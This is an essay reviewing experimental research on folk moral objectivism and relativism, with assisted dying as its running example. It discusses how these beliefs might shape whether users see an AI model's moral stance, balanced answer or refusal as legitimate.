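# Folk metaethics and the perceived legitimacy of AI models that take or refuse moral stances

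## Moral objectivism, moral relativism and the legitimacy of an AI model

Folk metaethics is what people without philosophical training think about whether moral questions can have correct answers and, if they can, what makes those answers correct. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it experimentally since the early 2000s, often by asking people about a moral disagreement between two humans. The same beliefs may matter when one of the parties is an AI model.

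Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient who wants to die (assisted dying). If the chatbot answers yes or no, it takes a moral stance. It might instead give a balanced answer that sets out the patient's claim to decide about their own death and the worry that frail people will be pressured to choose assisted dying, without endorsing either side. Or it might refuse, telling the user that it does not discuss such questions.

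Real replies can combine these options. A model that declines to give its own view and then lays out both sides has refused part of the request and given a balanced answer to the rest. A refusal can also express a stance. If a model tells a patient that it will not help draft a request for assisted death because doing so would be wrong, it has also made a moral judgment. Companies write rules that push their models towards one kind of reply or another, but these rules do not determine how users will perceive the reply.

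The user asked a moral question. The metaethical question is whether that moral question has a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion. People who agree on the moral question can disagree on the metaethical one. Two sisters may both think their father should be free to ask for help in dying, while one thinks anyone who disagrees is mistaken and the other thinks it is a matter for each person's conscience. In *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*, Goodwin and Darley (2009) call moral beliefs like the one the sisters share "first order" and beliefs about whether those beliefs are objectively correct "second order". They argue that asking people how strongly they agree with a moral claim will not reveal their second-order beliefs about it.

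In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave fifty Princeton undergraduates a statement that assisted death is permissible. The students leaned towards agreement, averaging 4.36 on a scale from 1 to 6, yet only 8 percent called the statement true and 90 percent called it an opinion or attitude. For a statement that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, 61 percent chose "true". People usually treat some moral questions as objective and others as not, and Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, names assisted suicide among the controversial issues that American respondents typically regard as subjective. So an American who asks a chatbot whether assisted death is permissible may well doubt that the question has a single correct answer, whatever the model replies.

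### Positions on moral truth

Moral objectivism is the view that moral claims such as "assisted dying is wrong" are true or false regardless of what any person or culture thinks. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, illustrate this with a computer screen, which would still be rectangular if everyone believed it was round. Objectivism leaves open which moral claims are true, so an objectivist may support assisted dying, oppose it, or be undecided but sure that there is a correct answer.

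Moral relativism is the view that a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. On the individual version, "assisted dying is wrong" is true for a speaker whose own standards condemn it and false for one whose standards allow it. On the cultural version, its truth depends on the society's standards instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but would be worth more if everyone thought it was worth more. For a relativist, wrongness resembles the diamond's price, which depends on what people think but which a person can still get wrong. Pölzler and Wright point out that a cultural relativist should say that when two members of one culture disagree about an act, at least one of them is mistaken, because a culture can have only one dominant view of it.

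Two further positions reject objectivism without making moral truth relative. According to error theory, a person who calls assisted dying wrong is trying to state a fact, but no moral facts exist, so the claim is never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with an atheist's view of the sentence "God loves you". According to non-cognitivism, the person is only expressing an attitude, not stating a fact, much as if they had said "Assisted dying!" in a tone of disapproval. Goodwin and Darley illustrate the difference between reporting an attitude and expressing one by comparing two responses to a sharp jab: "that hurts", which can be true or false, and "ouch", which cannot.

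Relativism is also easily confused with tolerance. Tolerance, the view that people should not interfere with those who disagree with them, is a moral claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats it as separate from any claim about moral truth. A relativist whose moral standards require a ban on assisted dying everywhere can campaign for one without contradiction. Whether relativists are in fact more tolerant than objectivists is an empirical question.

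A model can give a balanced answer to a moral question without implying relativism. A mathematics teacher can present the arguments for and against an unproved conjecture while being certain that it is either true or false. A user might still take "people disagree about this" to mean "there is no right answer", but that would be the user's inference.

### Scope, certainty and conviction

Goodwin and Darley distinguish the scope of a moral standard (how widely it applies) from its source (whether its truth depends on human attitudes). The belief that assisted dying is wrong in every country is about scope, and people can hold it whether or not they think moral truth depends on human attitudes. A person might believe that different duties bind different social castes and that this is simply how the universe is. On that view, the duties are objective but not universal. Another might believe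 that wrongness depends entirely on human attitudes but that all humans share the same underlying attitudes, so assisted dying is wrong for everyone without being objectively wrong.

Hardly anyone outside philosophy is likely to put their view in either of these ways, and Goodwin and Darley expect answers about scope and objectivity to correlate highly. But the distinction matters for interpreting the research. Developmental psychologists have long asked whether an act would still be wrong in a culture that had no rule against it. A "yes" shows that respondents apply the rule beyond their own culture, but not why they think the rule holds. They may base it on God or on the shared feelings of humanity.

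Even reference works define objectivism and relativism inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism includes universality in its definition of objectivism, while its entry on anti-realism contrasts relativism with "absolutism" and allows that a person can be both a relativist and an objectivist. Experiments differ too, and Moss et al. (2025) list studies that contrast realism with antirealism, absolutism with relativism, or objectivism with subjectivism. Results about "relativists" in two studies may therefore concern different groups of people.

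Being certain of a moral view is different from thinking it is objectively true. A physician may be convinced that there is a fact of the matter about assisted dying but have no confidence in any answer. A patient may be certain that it would be wrong for her and see no error in a neighbor who chooses it. Goodwin and Darley used statements of taste to check whether their students were using the word "true" to mean "I am sure". The students agreed more firmly that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton (4.87 out of 6) than they did with the statement about assisted death, yet only 3 percent called the Sinatra statement true. In a second experiment, the researchers asked instead whether there *can be* a correct answer, which is harder to read as a question about confidence, and 17 percent said yes for assisted death.

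Still, stronger agreement with the ethical statements in those experiments was correlated with higher objectivity scores, at .33 in the first experiment and .53 in the second. Researchers who want to show that a belief about moral truth has its own effect therefore have to control for strength of agreement.

Moral conviction overlaps with moral objectivism, but the two are distinct. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) measure conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs or to fundamental questions of right and wrong. They distinguish this from being certain of an attitude or finding it important. In the results they review, which cover 21 issues across three studies, moral conviction correlated at .50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at .44 with seeing it as universally applicable.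 A correlation of .50 is substantial, but it means that the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance. Some people may therefore care intensely about assisted dying and think that the answer is personal, while others regard the answer as a fact and do not much care.

The overlap between believing that a moral question has a correct answer and feeling strongly about it can mislead research on AI. A study might find that users who think assisted dying has a correct answer are angrier at a model that contradicts them. If the same users also feel most strongly about the issue, their anger may come from that feeling, and their view of moral truth may add nothing.

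### Perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an AI model, or the company that shaped it, is entitled to express or apply a moral view. A model expresses a view when it tells a user that assisted dying is wrong, and applies that view when it withholds information about clinics for that reason. A user could believe the model is entitled to express the view but not to apply it.

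This belief differs from trust, satisfaction and persuasion, which a survey might measure by mistake. Trust is the expectation that the model is competent and honest. A user can trust a chatbot to describe Oregon's law on assisted dying accurately and still think it should not judge whether the law is moral. Satisfaction is being pleased with the reply. The daughter of a dying man may find a balanced answer useless to her and still consider it the only proper answer for a machine to give. Persuasion is a change in what the user believes, and it can happen without the user accepting the model's authority. A model may persuade a user to share its view of assisted dying with a good argument, and the user may still think it had no right to give a verdict. Conversely, a family can accept a hospital ethics committee's right to rule and be certain that it ruled wrongly.

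Actual justification is different in kind from all of these. Whether a model or its maker is entitled to pronounce on assisted dying is a moral and political question. Counting users' opinions cannot answer it, because most users could be wrong to accept or to reject the model's authority.

In practice, people do not separate their judgment of an authority from their judgment of its verdicts. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the United States Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Skitka and colleagues report a study that compared people's views of the Court before the ruling with their reactions afterwards. People's moral conviction about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether they thought the decision fair and accepted it, and it mattered more than how legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand. Opponents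 with strong convictions judged the ruling unfair and non-binding even if they had started with a high opinion of the Court.

In another experiment in the same review, some participants had a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity with a position on abortion, and others did not. Participants thought it was fairer to have a say. But when their position on abortion was a matter of strong moral conviction, only the charity's aims, not whether they had a say, affected whether they thought the decision itself was fair.

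Unlike a supreme court's ruling, a chatbot's answer binds nobody, and few users can have as settled an opinion of a chatbot's legitimacy as Americans have of the Supreme Court's. Still, the court study gives a reason to be careful with any experiment that shows people a model's moral verdict and then asks whether the model should have given it. Some people will say no because they object to machines giving moral verdicts, and others only because they disagree with the verdict. Asking whether the model is entitled to give a verdict before showing it, or showing different people opposite verdicts, would help to separate the two groups.

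Users can also differ in what they object to. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the ethics of current AI systems extends that of their designers, and sometimes their users, because engineers choose which values to train into them. If so, "it has no business telling me that" could be an objection to any machine pronouncing on how people die, or to a particular company doing so. A user who objects to machines doing this would reject a moral stance from any model, while one who objects to the company might accept a stance from a model whose values came from somewhere else.

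We cannot tell from the definitions alone whether people's views about moral truth affect how readily they accept an AI model's moral stance, balanced answer or refusal, or in which direction. An objectivist who opposes assisted dying might welcome a model that is willing to call it wrong, and might find a balanced answer evasive. The same person might judge a model that calls it permissible more harshly than a relativist would, because an objectivist would think the model is mistaken and is repeating its mistake to everyone who asks. A relativist might not mind either verdict, or might ask whose standards it reflects and resent the model for using them. These are guesses about how people would reason if they applied their metaethical views consistently, and Goodwin and Darley's students were reacting to disagreement with another person, not with a machine.

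## Questionnaires on which moral questions people treat as objective

Most questionnaires on folk metaethics are based on one that Goodwin and Darley gave to fifty Princeton students in 2008. It contained two kinds of question about a moral statement, one about the statement itself and one about a person who rejects it. Later researchers used one or both kinds, changed the wording and the list of statements, and got very different totals of objectivist answers.

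### The Princeton experiments

The students first read 26 statements, each about morality, fact (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), social convention (wearing pajamas to a seminar is wrong) or taste (Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown). They marked how strongly they agreed with each statement and then classified it as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". This classification is a truth measure because it records what status the students think the claim has.

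The students then did an unrelated task while the experimenter read their answers and picked five statements on which each student had a firm view, two of them moral and three from the other categories. On a new sheet, the student learned that another participant sharply disagreed about each one, and had to say what they would privately conclude. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, or that they themselves might be mistaken and the other person correct, or they could write in something else. This disagreement measure is based on the idea that if a question has one correct answer, two people who give opposite answers cannot both be right.

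Goodwin and Darley combined the two measures into a score from 1 to 3. A student who called "cheating is wrong" true and thought that anyone who disagreed was surely mistaken scored 3. A student who called it an opinion and thought that neither person had to be mistaken scored 1. Mixed answers scored 2. In 11 of the 100 responses to moral statements, students called the statement true but allowed that the other person might not be mistaken, which is roughly what an individual relativist should say. In another 17, they called it an opinion but still insisted that the other person was mistaken. Goodwin and Darley suspected that this second combination was a sign of wavering or confusion, even though it was the more common of the two.

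Factual statements scored 2.91 on average, moral statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. The difference between each category and the next was statistically significant, and half of the responses to moral statements received the maximum score of 3. Goodwin and Darley concluded that people treat ethical beliefs almost as objectively as scientific ones.

That conclusion covers fewer moral questions than it seems to. The experimenter picked statements that students felt strongly about and tried to give everyone similar ones, so 84 percent of the students answered about cheating on a lifeguard exam, 60 percent about robbing a bank and 36 percent about opening fire on a crowd. Only 2 percent answered about assisted death, and nobody answered about abortion. The score of 2.56 is an average for acts that nearly everyone condemns. It also comes from only 35 of the 50 students,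 because the others gave at least one answer the researchers could not score.

The gap between morality and convention is even less secure. The conventions in this part of the experiment were mild, such as calling a teacher by their first name. On the truth measure, 86 percent of the students called it true that driving round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road is wrong, and 80 percent called it true that running a red light is wrong. No moral statement scored as high. When Goodwin and Darley adjusted for how strongly students agreed with each statement, the difference between morality and convention was no longer significant in this experiment, though it was significant in their second.

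Every student answered the truth measure for every statement they saw, so it gives a better picture of the range. The table shows those answers beside those from the second experiment, in which 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from the town's theological seminary said whether there can be a correct answer about whether each statement is true.

| Moral statement | Mean agreement, first experiment (1 to 6) | Called it "true", first experiment | Said there can be a correct answer, second experiment |
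|---|---|---|---|
| Opening gunfire on a crowded street is bad | 5.79 | 68% | not asked |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Assisting a dying friend's death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
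| Research on embryonic stem cells is permissible | 4.58 | 2% | 24% |
| Abortion in the first three months is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

The robbery statement replaced the one about gunfire halfway through the first experiment because people could imagine different events when they read about gunfire. One student supposed that the person who disagreed was picturing police officers shooting at a criminal.

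Low figures in the "true" column mostly reflect people who chose "opinion", because hardly anyone chose "false". For abortion, 92 percent chose "opinion" and 6 percent chose "false". The new question in the second experiment raised the figure for every statement that appears in both columns, including an elevenfold rise for abortion, but a wide gap remained between the acts that nearly everyone condemns and the issues that Americans argue about.

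Most participants treated some moral questions as having a correct answer and others as matters of opinion, so these percentages do not reflect a split between committed objectivists and committed relativists. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment put all eight of their moral statements in the same category, and only 9 of the 76 people in the second did so.

### Metaethical pluralism

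Someone who thinks people are objectivists could object that Goodwin and Darley decided for themselves which statements were moral. The students who called abortion a matter of opinion may not have thought of it as a moral question, in which case their answers show nothing about how they regard morality.

Wright, Grandjean and McWhite (2013) tested this by letting participants sort the statements into moral and non-moral ones themselves. Wright and Sarkissian report in *Folk Meta-Ethical Commitments* that participants did not regard giving to charity as a moral issue, so the worry had some basis. They also report that, among the issues participants did call moral, participants still treated discrimination and robbery as objective, but not abortion or assisted suicide. According to the review by Pölzler and Wright, the share of objectivist answers in this study and a companion study ranged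 from 5 to 85 percent across statements that most participants had themselves classed as moral. Wright and her coauthors called this pattern metaethical pluralism.

The average across all moral statements varies much more between studies than the pattern of which statements people treat as objective. In *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, Beebe asked 192 students at the University at Buffalo a single question: if someone disagrees with you about this, can both of you be correct, or must one of you be mistaken? On average, 34 percent said that someone must be mistaken about a moral statement, compared with 64 percent for factual statements and 10 percent for matters of taste. In Goodwin and Darley's Princeton study, by contrast, moral statements were treated as almost as objective as factual ones. Much of the difference probably comes from which statements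 were used. Beebe's students answered about ten moral statements, including the ones on abortion, assisted death and stem cells that Goodwin and Darley's second stage almost entirely left out. Of the ten, assisted death drew the fewest objectivist answers and treating someone poorly because of their race drew the most.

Beebe suggests another reason, that the Princeton students were reacting to a person who supposedly existed. He tested this by replacing "someone" with a specific fellow student, such as "Madeline B., a senior biology major". The share of objectivist answers to moral statements rose to 43 percent. In another version, he had students think about how much society disagrees on each issue before they answered, and the share fell to 29 percent. Neither change significantly affected answers about facts or taste.

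Whether people treat a moral question as objective also depends on the backgrounds of those who disagree about it. In six studies reported in *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues presented people with acts such as a father killing his child because he finds the child unattractive, or a man stabbing a passerby to test a new knife. When two of their classmates disagreed about whether the act was wrong, participants generally said that one of the two had to be mistaken. They said so less often when one judgment came from a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe, and even less often when it came from an extraterrestrial whose main aim in life was to make pentagrams.

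Pölzler and Wright report that this result has been replicated with children and with adults, but researchers dispute what it means. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that people are objectivists about any harmful act they perceive as unjust, and that participants may have made assumptions about the exotic stranger that the researchers never intended. The second point is a reasonable worry about extraterrestrials, but it has less force against the Buffalo experiment, where every student in the named version was disagreeing with someone from the same campus.

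### Other ways to reject objectivism

The studies so far offered people only two or three answers, which left out some views about moral truth. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, offered six: secular objectivism, objectivism on which moral facts depend on God's will, cultural relativism, individual relativism, error theory (no moral claim is true) and non-cognitivism (moral sentences only express attitudes). Participants answered some questions about morality in general and others about whichever of ten particular statements they had classed as moral. The survey took 45 minutes on average and included training on the difference between moral and metaethical claims. Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people, online and at the College of Charleston, and kept the 117 whose answers showed enough attention and understanding.

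The participants rejected objectivism in 77 percent of their answers about morality in general and in 89 percent of those about particular statements. Pölzler and Wright's review gives higher figures for the same survey, 87 and 92 percent, because it counts people who think that moral facts depend on God as rejecting objectivism. The original paper counts them as objectivists, on the ground that God's commands do not vary with what any human thinks.

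No participant was a consistent objectivist. Half gave consistently non-objectivist answers, but they did not stick to one non-objectivist view. On particular statements, 42 percent of answers fitted individual relativism, 24 percent cultural relativism and 20 percent non-cognitivism. Many people seemed to think that moral truth depends partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's.

Much of the gap between Pölzler and Wright's totals and Goodwin and Darley's comes from the follow-up questions. Suppose two Americans disagree about whether it is wrong to refuse someone a job because of their race. An objectivist will think that one of them is mistaken, but so will a cultural relativist, because both Americans belong to the same culture. Older disagreement measures counted both respondents as objectivists. Pölzler and Wright asked anyone who gave this answer to imagine the same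 dispute between people from two cultures, each agreeing with their own society. If respondents now said that both people were right, they were counted as cultural relativists. Pölzler and Wright used a third scenario, in which God had given the two parties different commands, to identify respondents who thought that moral truth depends on God.

About 44 percent of answers to the statement about racial discrimination in hiring initially held that one of the two people was mistaken. When the disagreement was between people from different cultures, 41 of those 44 percentage points shifted to cultural relativism, leaving almost no objectivists. In Goodwin and Darley's second sample, 79 percent had said that there could be a correct answer about such discrimination.

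Pölzler and Wright then rescored their data as earlier researchers had, counting every "one is right and the other is wrong" answer to the first scenario as objectivist. The objectivist share rose from 11 to 40 percent for particular statements and from 13 to 35 percent for morality in general. They made a similar adjustment to the truth measure, counting everyone who said that moral statements are true or false as an objectivist, although relativists think so too. This raised the share for particular statements from 11 to 44 percent.

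With the older coding, this sample looks much like Beebe's students in Buffalo. But the recoding does not produce an objectivist majority, and other features of the survey may have lowered the share of objectivist answers. Most of the questions offered four non-objectivist answers and only two objectivist ones, so careless respondents would have been counted as non-objectivists more often. None of the ten statements concerned murder or rape. And people who have just had a lesson in metaethics may give different answers from people who have not. Pölzler and Wright concede most of this and describe their findings as evidence about fairly reflective views.

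Other surveys suggest that many people choose the extra options. Beebe (2015), in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, describes an unpublished telephone survey across the United States in which he and David Sackris let people say that neither of two conflicting moral beliefs was true or false. This was the most popular non-objectivist answer. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, reasoned that people who believe in objective moral truth should also believe that societies can get objectively closer to it and that individuals can be objectively wrong about it. For the most part, their respondents did not believe these things, and they attributed less objectivity to moral progress, knowledge and error than to scientific progress, knowledge and error.

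Which coding is better depends on the purpose. A philosopher who wants to know whether people believe in mind-independent moral facts needs Pölzler and Wright's distinctions. The cruder measure may do as well or better at predicting how someone will react to being contradicted, since a cultural relativist and an objectivist will both think a compatriot who disagrees with them is mistaken.

### What goes with objectivist answers

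Perceived consensus, meaning how widely a person thinks their community shares a moral view, is among the best-supported predictors of whether they treat that view as objective. Wright and Sarkissian report that in later work by Goodwin and Darley, perceived consensus correlated at .84 with objectivity across statements. That correlation was calculated from averages for each statement, which smooths out differences between respondents and tends to produce high correlations. Wright, Grandjean and McWhite found a lower correlation of .36.

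The link between perceived consensus and perceived objectivity is at least partly causal. In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, Goodwin and Darley (2012) gave students invented figures for how many of their peers agreed with a moral statement. By Beebe's account, students who believed that most of their peers agreed were more likely to say that the statement had a correct answer. Wright and Sarkissian suggest that people who call the wrongness of robbery objective may mean only that practically everyone agrees about it, rather than that it is a fact regardless of human opinion. If so, a relativist could agree with them. But consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because Pölzler and Wright's participants mostly gave non-objectivist answers even about the statements they thought most widely accepted.

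In both the Buffalo and Princeton studies, stronger agreement also went with objectivist answers. Beebe's students held stronger opinions on the issues that they thought society disagreed about more, so strength of agreement is not simply a proxy for consensus. On a heated public controversy, therefore, a person's strong feelings favor the answer that opponents are mistaken, while their awareness of the controversy favors the answer that both sides could be right.

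Religion predicts objectivism mainly when people base their morality on it. Goodwin and Darley asked participants in their first two experiments what supported their moral beliefs, and whether right and wrong could exist without God. The 84 who did not cite a supreme being averaged 2.43 on the three-point objectivism scale. The 27 who cited one but thought that right and wrong could exist without God averaged 2.65. Another 12 cited one and either thought that morality would be impossible without God or were unsure, and they averaged 2.95. The last group was small, but a third experiment with 247 Princeton students found a similar pattern. It asked about a donation, a false alibi and an abortion. Grounding morality in God was the only factor that predicted objectivism about all three, while political attitudes did not predict it for any of them. The effects of grounding morality in God were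 small, and the one for the donation was only marginally significant.

In Pölzler and Wright's survey, the strength of people's religious beliefs correlated with objectivist answers at .34 for morality in general and .30 for particular statements. These correlations fell to about .18 or disappeared when the researchers set aside answers that made moral facts depend on God. A link between conservatism and objectivism about morality in general also disappeared. How much more objectivist religious people are therefore depends a good deal on whether truths decided by God count as objective.

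Princeton students who grounded their moral beliefs in God were more objectivist, and so were those who said that every good person on earth shares their moral beliefs. To the researchers' surprise, students who said that society could not survive without those beliefs were also more objectivist, though this link was less reliable. In the first experiment, students who cited none of these three supports had an average objectivism score of 1.5, and those who cited all three averaged 2.81. Saying that a moral belief was self-evidently true made no difference in either of the first two experiments.

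People also see moral beliefs about bad acts as more objective than moral beliefs about good acts, according to Goodwin and Darley's 2012 paper. For example, the first group of Princeton students agreed almost as firmly that anonymous giving is good as that bank robbery is bad, yet far fewer of them called the statement about giving true. Beebe suggests that respondents could answer this way without doubting moral truth. People can fulfil a duty to give in many ways, so if two of them disagree about how much to give and to whom, a respondent might reasonably say that neither is mistaken.

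Harm has a similar effect. Pölzler and Wright's review cites two studies in which people gave more objectivist answers about harmful wrongs than about harmless or merely symbolic ones. Sousa and colleagues would limit this effect to harms that people perceive as unjust. Both ideas fit the high scores for robbery and discrimination. They fit abortion less easily, since its opponents see it as a grave and unjust harm. The percentages are for whole samples, so they don't show whether those opponents answer differently from everyone else.

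According to the same review, people also tend to give more objectivist answers if they are less open to new experiences, are worse at considering alternative possibilities, argue to win rather than to learn, or strongly want to punish the wrongdoer. People who give more objectivist answers are also less tolerant of those who disagree. Some experimenters have reported making people more objectivist by disgusting them or by reminding them of God or death, but Pölzler and Wright are unsure whether those results would replicate.

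### Country and age

Most of these figures come from Americans, and many from American students. Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, surveyed people in China, Poland and Ecuador and found very similar patterns in all three groups. Strength of opinion and the level of agreement in society affected the answers there too, so the unevenness of people's answers is not limited to Americans. Three more countries are still a narrow basis for claims about people in general, and Pölzler and Wright warn that people outside the West may think about moral truth differently from their own participants.

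In all four countries that Beebe and his collaborators studied, people in their teens and twenties rejected objectivism more often than older adults did. Beebe and Sackris questioned about 2,500 people aged 12 to 88, and report in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) that younger participants gave fewer objectivist answers than older ones. Wright and Sarkissian, describing an early version of the American work, put the low point of objectivism between 17 and 29, with younger teenagers and older adults both more objectivist. The trend is the opposite among children. Heiphetz and Young (2016) cite several studies in which younger children were more likely than older ones to say that only one person could be right.

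Comparing people of different ages at one moment cannot show that people start out as objectivists, turn relativist around the time they leave home and later turn back, because today's sixty-year-olds may have been more objectivist at twenty than today's students are. Pölzler and Wright also describe the findings on adults as conflicting, and they cite their own survey, among others, as evidence of a different pattern. But if Beebe and Sackris are right, the undergraduates who filled in so many of these questionnaires belong to one of the least objectivist age groups, and the adult public is more inclined than they are to think that a moral question has a correct answer.

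## Whether the questionnaires measure beliefs about moral truth

In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, more students said it was true that running a red light is wrong than said it was true that opening fire on a crowded street is bad. If they understood "true" as "correct whatever anyone thinks", more of them believed this of a traffic rule than of the rule against shooting people. Hardly anyone can have believed it of a traffic rule, since everybody knows that people made up the traffic rules and could change them.

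The students may have been sorting the statements into facts and opinions, as children learn to do at school. "Running a red light is wrong" can be read as a report of what the traffic code forbids, and so as a fact. The statement about bank robbery called it "a morally bad action", which many people may take as a value judgment, and therefore an opinion, no matter how sure they are of it.

Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, argues that the question could not have separated objectivists from relativists even if every student had understood it. A relativist can call it true that running a red light is wrong, because it is true by the standards of a society with traffic laws. An error theorist should call every moral statement false. Goodwin and Darley counted both answers as objectivist. Only a non-cognitivist, who thinks that moral sentences merely express attitudes, has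 a reason to choose "an opinion or attitude". That option made up 62 percent of the answers to moral statements.

Most of those answers probably didn't come from convinced non-cognitivists. When Pölzler and Wright explained to their participants what it means for a sentence to be capable of truth or falsity, the participants classified moral sentences that way in about three quarters of their answers. The samples and statements differed, but the large difference in results suggests that the Princeton students used "opinion" more loosely, perhaps to mean that people disagree about the matter or that nobody can prove it.

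### How participants read the disagreement measure

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, make the broadest case against the questionnaires. They argue that most participants do not take the questions to be about the nature of moral truth, because the distinctions are unfamiliar and the questions can usually be read in a more everyday way.

Bush and Moss draw part of their evidence from Goodwin and Darley's data. The Princeton students had explained in writing why they thought the other person disagreed with them. Goodwin and Darley used these explanations to exclude anyone who had misunderstood the disagreement, and dropped 7 of the 102 responses. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the explanations. They counted an explanation as correct if it traced the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as in "the other person may have different values than I do". About 41 percent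 met this standard, 44 percent did not, and 15 percent were unclear.

Students who failed often assumed that the other person had an unusual case in mind. One guessed that anyone who defended robbing a bank must be thinking of "extreme circumstances". A student who believes this may well say that neither person is mistaken. The questionnaire will then record a relativist answer, even though the student and the imagined opponent might agree about every actual robbery.

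The percentages reflect only Bush's coding, which was strict. "The other person has clearly misplaced his or her conscience" counted as unclear, though most readers would take it as a comment on the other person's morals. But even if all the unclear explanations were correct, 44 percent would still be wrong. The misreading makes people who may be objectivists look like relativists, so it cannot explain why robbery and cheating scored so high.

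Other participants may take "both of you could be correct" to mean "either of you could be correct, for all anyone knows". Bush and Moss point to Beebe's findings about factual disagreements. In his study, 45 percent of American participants said that two people who disagree about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct, as did about half of the participants in China, Poland and Ecuador. Only 8 percent of the Americans said the same about a disagreement over whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Those who gave this answer about Caesar could be relativists about the past, but they more likely meant that nobody knows what he drank.

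This reading would also explain the link between perceived consensus and objectivist answers. People may feel surer of a view that everyone around them shares, which may make them more willing to call a dissenter mistaken. But uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because Beebe's students held stronger opinions on the more contested issues.

Asking people directly about "objective" truth is no more reliable. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After the two researchers discussed their codings of the answers, one judged that three people had given the intended meaning, and the other judged that nobody had. About 40 percent described something closer to relativism, such as that "everyone has different views on what is moral or not". Others took "objective" to mean "unbiased", which the word can also mean. A survey that asked chatbot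 users whether a moral question has an objective answer would have the same problem.

Researchers who defend the questionnaires can also cite participants' own words. Pölzler (2016) notes that when Wright, Grandjean and McWhite asked people to explain their answers, the explanations often roughly matched the positions that the answers were supposed to indicate. Wright and her coauthors accept a rough match, but Bush and Moss want evidence that a participant has grasped a precise distinction. Hopster takes a middle view, granting that the experiments don't fully match the philosophical theories but thinking that the findings still put some pressure on arguments for moral realism.

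### Disagreement with distant cultures

The dispute over distant cultures is also about what participants imagine. Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that "at least one of the judges must be mistaken" about an act such as stabbing a passerby to test a knife. In their first study, average agreement was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one belonged to an isolated Amazonian tribe, and 3.2 when one was an extraterrestrial. They found similar results when they changed who committed the act and where. They concluded that people have relativist leanings that don't show when researchers ask only about disagreements between people of similar backgrounds.

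Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants were excusing the outsider for misunderstanding the act. A tribesman, for example, might think the victim had agreed to be stabbed as part of a ritual. He and the American would then be judging different acts, so even an objectivist could say that neither was mistaken.

They first repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline, from 5.8 to 4.9 to 4.3. They also asked participants whether they had assumed that the second judge understood that the victim did not want to be harmed. Agreement fell from 5.7 for the American to 4.5 for the tribesman and 3.4 for the extraterrestrial. Participants who assumed less understanding gave fewer objectivist answers.

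But this assumption accounted for only part of the decline. When Sousa and colleagues controlled for it, and for whether the judge knew that Americans condemn such acts, agreement was still 0.72 points lower for the tribesman and 1.11 points lower for the extraterrestrial. The remainder could reflect other, unmeasured misunderstandings or real relativism.

They next tried to rule out the misunderstanding in an experiment with 244 people. The victim was now "innocent" and stabbed "against their will", and the second judge thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants chose between saying that only the American judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter.

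| Second judge | Only the condemning judge is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Extraterrestrial without love or pain | 53% | 28% | 19% |

The difference between the American and the tribesman was no longer statistically significant, though with about 80 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Answers still differed clearly for the extraterrestrial, so in a third experiment Sousa and colleagues varied whether it understood that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts. At least 70 percent of participants said that only the American was correct when the extraterrestrial understood this, whether or not it could feel pain itself, compared with 48 percent when it did not understand.

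This third experiment is the best evidence for Sousa and colleagues' explanation, because it manipulated understanding directly. The second experiment changed several things at once, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which change mattered. The third experiment is weaker evidence for their explanation when it is applied to human cultures, since nobody doubts that someone from an Amazonian tribe knows that stabbing hurts.

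Two further experiments tested their positive claim, that people are objectivists about harm they see as unjust. Participants read about a tribe that permits a killing or stabbing, then judged whether an outsider was correct to say the act was wrong regardless of the tribe's norms. In the final experiment, 92 percent agreed with the outsider when a father killed a healthy child for being unattractive, and 37 percent agreed when the child was dying of a contagious disease. But someone who thinks that killing the dying child is objectively permissible would also reject the outsider's claim. Much of the gap may therefore reflect which killings people condemn, rather than what they think makes a condemnation true.

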